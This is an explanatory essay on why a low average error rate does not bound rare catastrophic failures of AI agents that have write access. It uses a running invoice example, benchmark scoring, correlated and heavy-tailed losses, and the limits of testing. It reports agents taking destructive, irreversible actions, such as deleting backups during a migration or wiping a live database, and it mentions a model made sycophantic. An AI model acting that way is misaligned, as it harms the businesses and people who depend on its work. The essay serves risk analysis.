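# Rare, high-impact failures of long-running AI agents, and why a low average error rate does not bound them

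## AI agents, write access and the ways their failures are counted

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or calling web services. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists modifying code, managing databases and coordinating complex workflows among the tasks that deployed agents now perform on their own. Many of their mistakes waste a few minutes of someone's time. Very occasionally, an agent makes a mistake that can do more harm than all its others combined, such as erasing the only copy of a company's records. Developers usually report an agent's performance as an average, the share of tasks it gets right, which gives no useful upper limit on the harm from these rare failures.

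### What happens in a run

A run, which papers often call a trajectory or a rollout, is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first action to last. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, describe a loop in which the agent observes its environment, plans and selects an action with the help of its memory, carries out the action, updates its memory with the result, and begins again. The model writes each action as text in an agreed format. Ordinary software around the model executes that text as a command and returns the output to the model as text.

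Take an everyday coding job. A small company that rents out holiday flats has some customers in its database twice, and those customers get two invoices. An engineer asks an agent to fix this. The run might go like this:

1. Search the project's files for the word "invoice".
2. Open the billing code and the description of the customer table.
3. Edit the code so that it looks for an existing customer before creating a new one.
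4. Run the project's tests. One fails because of a misspelt variable.
5. Correct the spelling and run the tests again. They pass.
6. Write a short script that merges the duplicate customers already in the database.
7. Run the script on a staging copy, which exists for trying things out.
8. Run the script on the live database.

Until the last command, the agent has worked only on copies. The live database is part of the production system, which customers or staff depend on. Changing it requires write access, which is permission to change or delete data as well as read it. This permission is often broad. A credential that lets the agent merge two customer records may also let it delete them, or delete the whole table, and if the same credential covers the backups, the agent can delete those too.

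With a chatbot, a person has to act on a mistake before it can do damage. If the engineer had asked a chatbot for the merging script, she would have had to run it herself, and she might have spotted the fault first. The agent runs its own script seconds after writing it, so nobody has a chance to step in before the damage is done unless something forces the agent to wait.

Agents also cannot always recover from their mistakes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the things general-purpose AI systems still struggle with, even though the same systems handle expert-level questions in mathematics and science.

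A run's horizon is its length, in time or number of actions. Wang and colleagues measure a task's horizon as the fewest actions needed to complete it, which is eight for finding and buying a pair of wireless headphones under $200. They note that small error rates compound over steps that depend on each other. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the run, it completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). This calculation underestimates the success rate of agents that repair some of their own mistakes, as with the misspelt variable above, and researchers dispute whether the chance of failing stays constant during a run.

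### How benchmarks score a run

A benchmark consists of fixed tasks and a fixed way of checking the results. For coding tasks, the check is typically a set of automated tests on the final state of the agent's work. Each run scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not, and the benchmark reports the mean score across tasks. An agent that passes 97 of 100 tasks has a success rate of 97% and an average error rate of 3%.

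Here are four ways the invoice job could end, supposing that the final test checks that billing works and that no customer appears twice.

| How the run ends | Score | Loss to the company |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fixes the code and merges the right records | 1 | None |
| A misspelt variable stays in the code, and the agent stops before touching the live database | 0 | A few minutes of an engineer's time |
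| The script treats everyone who shares an email address as one customer, so couples and families lose their separate bookings | 1 | Days of repair and some angry guests |
| The script deletes the customer table and the backups | 0 | The records, for good |

The run that scrambled people's bookings therefore scores higher than the run with a spelling mistake, which gets the same zero as a run that loses every customer record. Rabanser and colleagues criticize mean success rates in general because they cannot distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files. A mean success rate also cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same few tasks, which an operator could learn to avoid, from one that fails just as often but at random.

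A benchmark that checks only the end state also misses harmful steps along the way. Wang and colleagues describe a database migration in which the agent deleted the backup before the data had finished transferring. The migration then failed, and there was no backup to restore. If it had succeeded, a test of the finished database would have found nothing wrong, and the benchmark would have recorded a success even though a single network fault during the transfer could have caused permanent data loss.

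Code that passes a benchmark's tests can still fail human review. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief second-hand summary, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, because of poor quality or broken conventions. The summary doesn't explain how the maintainers judged the changes, so the figure deserves some caution.

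Benchmarks could record more than this. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of reliability, among them a safety score for which a second language model reads each run and looks for violations of a list of constraints, such as a ban on destructive operations. Each violating run gets a severity weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The score is then

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of the runs with a violation).

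This measure improves on pass or fail because it accounts for what the agent did along the way and how bad it was. But it is still an average, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a violation of the worst grade in 1% of runs (1 − 0.01 × 1). Because the weights stop at 1, destroying a company can count for at most four times as much as a minor violation.

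Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. They treat any worsening in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. They also tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, as measured by the qualities they do average.

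### Severity, tails and failures that come together

The severity of a failure is how much loss it causes, whether in money, working hours, lost data or harm to people. It depends on the circumstances as much as on the agent's action. If an agent deletes the customer table, recovery takes an hour if last night's backup is sound, but the company may go out of business if there is no backup.

A catastrophic failure is one whose loss is very large for those affected and hard or impossible to undo. Whether a loss is catastrophic depends on who bears it, so one that would close the holiday-flat company would be minor for a bank. If an operator ranked all of an agent's failures from smallest loss to largest, the catastrophic ones would be at the far end, which statisticians call the tail. These failures are rare, so few appear in any test, and they have little effect on the average error rate even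 when they account for most of the money lost.

Other industries set targets specifically for rare, severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Because the target covers only catastrophic errors and is measured against flight hours, an airline cannot make up for a crash with many smooth landings.

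Failures are correlated when a shared cause makes them tend to happen together. Suppose a thousand companies each give one job a day to agents running on the same model, and the average error rate is 1%. That could mean ten failures every day, scattered among companies that each deal with their own. It could also mean 99 days without a failure, followed by a day when a faulty model update makes all thousand agents fail at once. The average is the same, but on the day of the faulty update every company needs the same few specialists and the same support desk, and a company that had planned to fall back on a supplier finds that the supplier's agent has failed too.

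### How long agents now work unaided

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time that humans typically take to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it from the times skilled people take on a set of tasks and the model's success rates on the same tasks. It also publishes a stricter version, at 80%. The time horizon measures human working time, so a model with a time horizon of eight hours may do the work in much less than eight hours. One task that takes a specialist about eight hours, according to a review of the paper on emptysqua.re, is making a Python program run faster by moving its calculations to a graphics processor.

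Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported in March that METR had estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test set contained few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long those take humans instead of measuring it. She adds that the best models had solved nearly all the tasks, which made it very hard to distinguish levels of capability in that range. Horizons are shorter at 80% success, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads one of four hours off METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model.

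Cotra's remarks in March concerned METR's older set of tasks. METR has since changed the set, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, says that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

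These figures do not show how long an agent can safely work. One reason is that the scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR (2026) estimated in a March note that errors in the human times might inflate the best models' 50% horizons, and that a correction could cut them by around 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. The kind of work matters even more. In a January list of the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

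Agents do worse in records of real work than on METR's benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and still finds a gap of more than thirtyfold between the benchmark and real work. He notes that part of this gap was predictable, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the field may be up to ten times faster.

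All of these horizons describe success rates of 50% or 80%, and hardly anyone would give write access to an agent that fails one job in five. An operator would want at least 99%, but time horizons can't be measured reliably at that level. METR (2026) estimates that a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or unfair. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect model would score at most 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. METR adds that a set of tasks without enough variety or realism could miss the kind of task on which the agent fails in actual use.

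Suppose, though, that a vendor did all this properly and could show that its agent succeeds on 99% or even 99.9% of jobs like the one with the invoices. A company that runs a thousand such jobs a week should then expect about ten failures a week at 99%, or about one at 99.9%. A failure might be a misspelt variable or the loss of the customer table and its backups. The success rate counts each as one failure, so the operator can't use it to judge how much damage the worst failure could do.

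## Why a low average error rate can sit alongside a high risk of disaster

The error rate does set one limit on disasters. If a test scores every catastrophe as an error, an agent can't cause catastrophes more often than it makes errors. Writing ε for the average error rate and D for a catastrophic failure in a given run,

P(D) ≤ ε.

An agent that fails in 0.1% of its runs causes a catastrophe in at most one run in a thousand, because every catastrophe is also a failure. This limit is of little use to someone deciding whether to give the agent write access. It caps how often catastrophes happen, but not how much damage they do. It also applies to a single run, and operators run agents thousands of times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe can be much higher. And it holds only if the test that measured the failure rate caught every catastrophe and the agent meets the same conditions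 in use as it did in the test.

### Two agents

Suppose an operator has to choose between two agents. Agent A makes an error in 5% of runs, and each error costs $100 to put right. Agent B makes an error in only 1% of runs. Nearly all of B's errors also cost $100, but in one run in 100,000 it destroys something worth $10 million. The expected loss per run is the sum of each cost multiplied by its probability:

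- Agent A: 0.05 × $100 = $5
- Agent B: 0.00999 × $100 + 0.00001 × $10,000,000 ≈ $1 + $100 = $101

B makes a fifth as many errors as A but loses about 20 times as much money. Almost all of B's loss comes from one in every thousand of its errors.

The operator would probably not find this out by testing. A test of 1,000 runs has about a 1% chance (1 − 0.99999^1000) of including at least one of B's disasters. In the other 99% of tests, the operator sees about 50 errors from A and about ten from B, all costing $100. Recording the cost of each error doesn't help, because the recorded costs also favour B, at about $1 a run against A's $5. The operator would need about 69,000 runs of B for an even chance of seeing at least one disaster.

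Even the true expected loss can look harmless. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, consider an agent that usually causes almost no loss but has a small probability of causing an extreme one. The expected loss is roughly that probability times the extreme loss, so it can be small even when the extreme loss is enormous. If B's disaster happened once in ten million runs, it would add only $1 to the expected loss per run, but the first disaster would still bankrupt a company worth $1 million.

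If no failure can cost more than L, the expected loss per run is at most ε × L. For agent B, this bound is 1% × $10 million, or $100,000 a run, about a thousand times its actual expected loss. The operator can make the bound useful by lowering L with a loss cap, a technical limit on how much damage one failure can do.

There is some evidence that real models with similar error rates differ in how bad their errors are, though it comes from question answering, not from agents. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 open-weight models 10,000 factual questions. Other language models graded the severity of each wrong answer from 0.5 (a slight imprecision) to 4 (a confident invention), and three people graded a sample of 519 answers as a check. In 58 of the 210 possible pairs of models, the two models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but differed, by more than chance would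 explain, in how often they gave answers of severity 3 or worse.

Wang's headline count is higher, at 85 pairs, but it depends on fitting a curve to the grades. The count drops to 31 when the grades come from language models alone. Using those grades and a single cut-off for all the models gives counts from 2 to 38. Wang, an independent researcher, also proves that a model's error rate doesn't determine how severe its errors are. Much as in the example of A and B, the proof holds the error rate fixed and allows any distribution of severity for the errors.

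### Fixing the common faults

Suppose an agent errs in 2% of runs. Its developers review the failures and fix the common faults, such as misspelt variables and badly formatted dates, until the error rate falls to 0.2%. The agent also has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 million disaster, which is unrelated to these faults and has never appeared in a test run.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
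| Average error rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Chance of disaster per run | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Share of errors that are disasters | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Expected loss per run | about $102 | about $100 |

Although the agent makes a tenth as many errors, the expected loss has fallen by less than 2%. The customers encounter fewer small faults, but their chance of losing everything is the same as before.

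The essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a fire insurer that, after every large fire, finds a way to prevent fires of that kind. Within a few years it has eliminated the $5 million claims that occurred about once a year, and within a few decades the $25 million claims that occurred about once a decade. By then it has eliminated 95% of the fires. But fires of different sizes tend to have different causes, so the once-a-century fires are as likely as ever, and in the essay's model those were always the fires that would bankrupt the company.

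### More actions, more runs, more agents

Small chances of disaster compound over many actions, just as small error rates compound over the steps of a task. If q is the chance that a single action causes a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in N independent actions is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

The expected number of disasters is N × q. If q is one in a million and a company's agents take a million actions a day, the company should expect one disaster a day on average. Some days will have none and others two or three, and the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%.

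The same formula applies to whole runs and to fleets of agents at many companies. The table shows results for the company from earlier, with a thousand jobs a week, and for a vendor with a thousand such customers.

| What is counted | q | N | Expected disasters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions at one company, in a day | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| Runs at one company, in a year | 1 in 100,000 | 52,000 | 0.52 | 41% |
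| Runs across the vendor's fleet, in a year | 1 in 100,000 | 52 million | 520 | practically 100% |

A customer and a vendor can therefore reach different conclusions about the same agent, because the customer will more likely than not get through the year without a disaster, while the vendor will hear of ten disasters a week.

The inequality from the start of this section quickly becomes uninformative as the number of runs grows. The chance of at least one catastrophe in N runs is at most N × ε. With an error rate ε of 1%, that limit reaches 100% after a hundred runs and rules nothing out from then on.

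Longer runs raise the risk of disaster because they contain more actions. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a run of ten actions has a chance of about one in 100,000 and a run of a thousand actions about one in 1,000. A developer who tests an agent on ten-action tasks and then sells it for thousand-action tasks has multiplied the risk per run by about a hundred without changing the model. This calculation assumes that every action is equally dangerous, which is surely false, since deleting a database table can do far more damage than reading a file. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the general point about the company's own long-running model, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

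The number of incidents can rise even as the rate per use falls. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurers, researchers and a company that specialises in AI insurance, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that incidents involving the most advanced AI systems grew by about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350% a year. Over the two years, the number of incidents therefore roughly quadrupled, while incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They warn that the data are noisy and that their index combines very different kinds of incident, so the precise figures shouldn't carry much weight.

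### When the test misses the disaster

The error rate also doesn't limit how often catastrophes happen if the test scores some of them as successes, as when the script in the invoice example scrambled couples' bookings and still passed. An agent could then cause catastrophes with a measured error rate of zero.

Even a test that catches every disaster measures the error rate only under its own conditions. Suppose the live database has the same name as the staging copy in one real job in 10,000, but in none of the test jobs. If the agent wipes the wrong database in a tenth of the jobs where the names match, the test will show no disasters however many times the developer runs it, but the agent will cause an average of one per 100,000 real jobs.

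OpenAI had a milder version of this problem. During limited internal use of its long-running model, the company saw kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and paused access. It then built new evaluations from those failures, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

Conventional software has the same weakness. A reply under *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes the end of Knight Capital, the largest high-frequency trader in US shares in 2012. According to the reply, the firm had a component that sent random orders to a simulated market, and on 1 August somebody accidentally connected it to the real one. Testing would not have caught the mistake, because it happened during deployment, which the firm's tests did not cover. Knight fixed the problem in about 45 minutes, too late to save the company.

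### When failures come together

The formula 1 − (1 − q)^N assumes that runs fail independently, but the expected number of disasters, N × q, does not depend on that assumption. A fleet that makes 100,000 runs a day, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster, will average one disaster a day even if the disasters have a common cause.

If runs fail independently, the worst day in a typical year would have about five disasters. At $10 million each, they would cost $50 million, which a large insurer could plan for. Suppose instead that all the disasters come from a shared fault, like the faulty model update described earlier. The fault occurs on one day in a thousand and ruins 1,000 of that day's runs. The average disaster rate is unchanged, but a day with the fault costs $10 billion.

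It takes very little correlation to do this. If ρ is the correlation between any two runs, the variance of the daily number of disasters is

N × q × (1 − q) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ].

In this example ρ is only about 0.01, but multiplied by 100,000 runs, it makes the variance about a thousand times what it would be if the runs were independent.

Correlation also makes a dangerous fleet look safe for longer. If runs were independent, the fleet would have its first disaster within days, but with the shared fault it has about a 70% chance (0.999^365) of getting through its first year without one. An operator who judged by a clean first-year record would conclude that the agents were extremely reliable.

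Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so one provider's mistake could affect agents at thousands of businesses at once. They give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI made more agreeable in 2025. OpenAI reversed the change a week later because many users found the model sycophantic. Trout and colleagues are also somewhat reassured that each provider offers several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a second provider as a backup. A backup helps when the first model is unavailable, but it can't restore a database table that the first model has already deleted.

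Using several providers does not guarantee independent failures either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, so counting providers may overstate how diverse a system is. The idea that widely shared decision tools produce correlated failures goes back to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021). *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off overall than independent, noisier judgments would.

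*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives much larger numbers. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of that correlation comes from measuring error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, even if they have nothing in common. These studies also measured wrong answers and bad forecasts, not destructive actions, so they are weak evidence about how often agents on different models would wipe databases on the same day, though a correlation of 0.01 was enough in the example above.

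### Heavy tails

So far every disaster has cost the same $10 million. Real losses vary in size, and in some fields a few of them outweigh all the rest. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed. A simple one is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss is larger than x is

P(loss > x) = x^(−α), for any x of at least 1.

The smallest possible loss here is 1 unit, which could stand for $1,000. The exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare, and a lower α means a heavier tail.

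With an exponent of 1.1, the median loss is about 1.9, the value of x at which x^(−1.1) equals one half. The mean is α / (α − 1), or 1.1 / 0.1 = 11. So the average loss is almost six times the median, and about 93% of losses are smaller than average. The worst 1% of losses make up about 66% of the total, and the worst one in a million make up 28%.

The average of a sample of such losses is usually below the true mean of 11, because much of the mean comes from losses so rare that the sample probably doesn't include them. Half of all samples of 1,000 losses average less than about 6, and half of all samples of a million average less than about 8.4. Larger samples reduce the typical shortfall, but even among very large samples, about nine in ten average less than 11. The rest include a giant loss and overestimate the mean, sometimes by a great deal.

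Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, calculates how slowly averages of fat-tailed data converge. For a Pareto distribution in which 20% of people own 80% of the land, it takes about 100 billion observations to reduce the error in the average as much as 30 observations do for a normal distribution. He recommends estimating the exponent from the data and calculating the mean from that. This makes better use of the sample, but a small error in the exponent can still change the mean a lot. An exponent of 1.05 gives a mean of 21, while an exponent of 1.2 gives a mean of 6.

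The worst loss so far is also a poor guide to how large future losses could be. Taleb describes a planner who builds flood defences to withstand the worst flood on record and assumes nothing worse can happen, even though that flood was itself worse than any before it. An operator who sets aside only enough money to cover the worst loss an agent has caused so far is making the same mistake.

If the exponent is 1 or lower, the mean is infinite. The fire insurer in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* has claims of this kind, so its expected loss is infinite however many ordinary fires it prevents. Several readers objected that nobody can lose an infinite amount. One proposed a ceiling of $10 billion, the loss if every insured building burned down, and concluded that the company would then be profitable. That seems too optimistic, because on the essay's curve claims would still average on the order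 of $100 million a month, against revenue of $2.5 million. Another reader argued, more convincingly, that insurers set policy limits, so claims can follow a power law in every case seen so far and still never exceed the limit. The distribution of small losses is therefore weak evidence about the largest ones, in either direction.

Nobody has enough data to say whether losses from agents follow a curve like this. Trout and colleagues think they could become heavy-tailed if the industry makes little effort to control the worst cases. They contrast an early dispute over a refund policy invented by an airline's chatbot with a later lawsuit in which a solar company said false claims in Google's AI search feature had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. A few lawsuits about chatbots and search are weak evidence about agents with write access. If losses are heavy-tailed, though, insurers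 face a problem. Insurance normally gets safer as a company sells more policies, but when one loss can far exceed all the others combined, each new policy adds more catastrophic risk than its premium covers.

### Averaging the worst cases

Like the average, value-at-risk can hide disasters, even though it focuses on the worst runs. Value-at-risk at the 1% level is the loss that no more than 1% of runs exceed. For agent A it is $100. For agent B it is zero, because 99% of B's runs cost nothing, so B looks perfectly safe by this measure. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that value-at-risk limits how often failures happen but gives no information about how severe they are.

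Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss over the worst 1% of runs, or whatever share the operator picks. For agent A it is still $100. Agent B's worst 1% of runs consists of all its runs with errors, including the disasters, and their average cost is about $10,100. In the Pareto example, value-at-risk at 1% is about 66 and conditional value-at-risk is about 724. Some measures also give more weight to an outcome the worse it is. Pan and colleagues use one of these to decide at each step whether an agent's next action fits within a risk budget for the whole run.

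These measures describe the right quantity, but estimates of them can't account for disasters that didn't occur in the test. In 99 out of 100 tests of 1,000 runs, agent B's worst ten runs would all cost about $100, and its estimated conditional value-at-risk would be about the same as A's. To get a realistic figure, the operator has to assume something about the losses that haven't happened yet.

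Training an agent on conditional value-at-risk doesn't always reduce disasters. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) reports a simulation in which software agents, trained by trial and error, defend a computer network. The agents trained on conditional value-at-risk had catastrophic episodes 9% of the time, against 1% and 1.5% for two versions trained without it, though those two rates come from only one catastrophe in 100 episodes and three in 200. Another version had no catastrophic episodes, but its average result over its worst tenth of episodes was much worse than that of a version with catastrophes in 3.5% of episodes. Two reasonable measures of the tail can therefore rank the same agents differently, so an operator should decide which losses matter before choosing a measure.

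### When fewer errors do mean fewer disasters

A sensible objection to all this is that better agents tend to make fewer mistakes of every kind. The chance of disaster is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that turn out to be disasters:

P(D) = ε × P(D given an error).

If the share of errors that are disasters stays the same, halving the errors halves the disasters. This is plausible when disasters and small errors have the same causes. For example, an agent that is careless about which database it is connected to might waste an hour or destroy the customer table, and a more careful model would do both less often. One reply to *What's Hard About Long Tails?* similarly argues that an AI system good at generalising would also handle rare cases well.

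Another reply is that the big technology companies build extremely complex software by writing buggy code and fixing problems as they come up. The essay's author agrees, but answers that these companies can tolerate their remaining bugs because most do little harm. If even one bug in a hundred killed somebody, the companies would have been sued out of business years ago. Fixing errors one by one works well when the loss from each error has a low limit. If no failure can cost more than $1,000, a 1% error rate means an expected loss of at most $10 a run, and cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers that maximum to $1.

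The share of errors that are disasters often changes, though. Developers fix the faults they see in tests, which are mostly the common ones, so rare faults make up a larger share of the errors that remain. In the table above, disasters went from one error in 2,000 to one in 200. Wang tested something close to this with question answering, using each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors it would make on hard ones. The predicted order of the models matched the actual order only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.44 against the standard of 0.75 that Wang had set in advance. The predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none. Wang attributes the low predictions to the hard questions, which made errors of every severity more common.

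Operators also change how they use an agent once it seems reliable. They give it longer jobs and more valuable systems, and they stop checking its work. If the agent's chance of disaster per run falls to a tenth of what it was, but the company gives it ten times as many jobs on databases worth ten times as much, the expected loss per year grows tenfold.

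## Why testing and training seldom reach rare combinations of conditions

The average error rate is a poor guide to disasters, so a developer might try to measure them directly by running the agent thousands of times on a test copy of a company's systems and counting how often it destroys something. The count will usually be zero, and how reassuring that is depends mostly on the number of runs.

### How much a clean test proves

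Suppose an agent has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that N runs all pass without a catastrophe is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

The larger p is, the less likely a clean test becomes. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of p that would produce a clean test only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pN) equal to 0.05 gives pN = 2.996, which is close enough to 3 that the result is called the rule of three. After N runs without a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on the catastrophe rate is

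p ≤ 3/N.

A thousand clean runs therefore rule out only failure rates above 3 in 1,000. The table shows the testing needed to rule out lower rates if each run lasts eight hours.

| Catastrophe rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.7 years |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 270 years |
| Above 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 2,700 years |

A developer could run a thousand copies of the agent at once and finish the last test in under three years, but each copy would need its own realistic company to work on, with a database, backups and messages from colleagues. If one catastrophe occurred during the test, the developer would need about 4.7 million runs to support the same claim. In practice, the developer would change the agent after a catastrophe, and the earlier runs would be tests of the old version.

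An operator's own clean record proves just as little. A company that runs 52,000 jobs in a year without a catastrophe can put the rate below 3 in 52,000, which still allows for three catastrophes in the next 52,000 jobs. Whether the clean record covers a week or a decade, the upper limit allows for three catastrophes in the next period of the same length.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result from the other main school of statistics, which starts from an observer's prior beliefs and updates them. For an observer who starts with no view about a program's reliability, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing, after a failure-free time t₀, is

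t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After one year without a failure, this observer should give the program a 50% chance of another such year and about a 9% chance of ten more. An observer can justify more confidence after that year only by having been more confident before it. In one of the paper's examples, someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million hours without failing must have believed roughly that before the test.

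A developer might base such a belief on its track record, which Littlewood and Strigini also consider. If a method of building software has succeeded all n times it was used, and the observer again starts with no view, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer whose last five models caused no catastrophe, that is 6/7, or about 86%, and even this figure assumes the new model resembles the old ones.

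### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers worked through this problem for aircraft decades ago. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a single copy would run for about 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at the same time would take about 114 years to produce the first failure. Aircraft need such strict targets because fleets fly so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years.

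Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs. If an input arrives only once a month, and a tester can run each one in a tenth of a second, the test takes 16 days. Removing the wait between inputs doesn't help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, and it probably doesn't help much with agents, since the model's own computing time makes up a large part of a long run.

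Fixing each failure as it appears doesn't solve this problem. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from the testing of a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Their explanation is that the faults that cause the most failures appear first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing them improves reliability less. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

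Fixing one fault can introduce another, and nothing limits how bad the new fault is. This seems more serious for AI agents. Retraining a model to fix one failure also changes its behaviour on unrelated tasks, whereas a programmer who corrects one line of conventional software can usually tell which other parts of the program depend on it.

Computers have become far cheaper since then, so developers can simulate many more runs. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this has made very long tests feasible. They argue that the main doubt then shifts from the number of runs to the simulated environment and the software that decides whether a run has passed. If a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the simulation leaves out the condition that causes disasters, no number of clean simulated runs can make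 the developer more than 95% confident that the agent is safe.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical class of systems, even though another part of the standard calls ultra-high reliability very difficult to demonstrate that way.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applies the same calculation to driverless cars, starting from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. By the rule of three (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million), driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths did occur, estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8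 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

Kalra and Paddock estimated that testing for common harms would take much less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. If self-driving cars injured nobody, 3.9 million miles, or about two months of driving, would be enough to establish that their injury rate was no higher.

The record since then supports both claims. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had on the same streets, a reduction of 55 crashes. Those numbers imply about 58 crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo. Allowing for chance, a count of three is compatible with an expected number of up to about nine, still far below 58. So a long enough record can measure the rate of crashes that human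 drivers have about once in five million miles.

Waymo doesn't report deaths as a separate category, and it still doesn't claim a result for them because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference. These figures are the company's own, although it publishes the underlying data and has had its methods peer reviewed. It also pools miles from many software versions, since each version alone would have too few. That seems reasonable for measuring the overall effect of driverless cars, but a pooled rate is weaker evidence about the latest version.

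Vendors of AI agents could collect similar records. The vendor with 52 million runs a year and ten disasters a week could estimate its disaster rate quite well within a few months. But at $10 million per disaster, each week of data would cost customers $100 million. Waymo's record is also easier to interpret, because US regulators require companies to report crashes, and one mile in Phoenix resembles another, while two agent jobs may have little in common except the model.

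### The arithmetic of combinations

Rare disasters are often rare because several ordinary things have to go wrong together. In the invoice job, the company might lose its customer records for good only if all of these are true:

- The staging copy has the same name as the live database.
- The agent's credential also covers the backups.
- The off-site copy of the backups is out of date.
- The merging script has a fault that deletes too much.
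- The engineer who usually watches the job is away.

If five independent conditions are each present in 5% of runs, all five coincide in 0.05^5 of runs, or about 3 in 10 million. A developer would need, on average, 3.2 million ordinary test runs to see the combination once.

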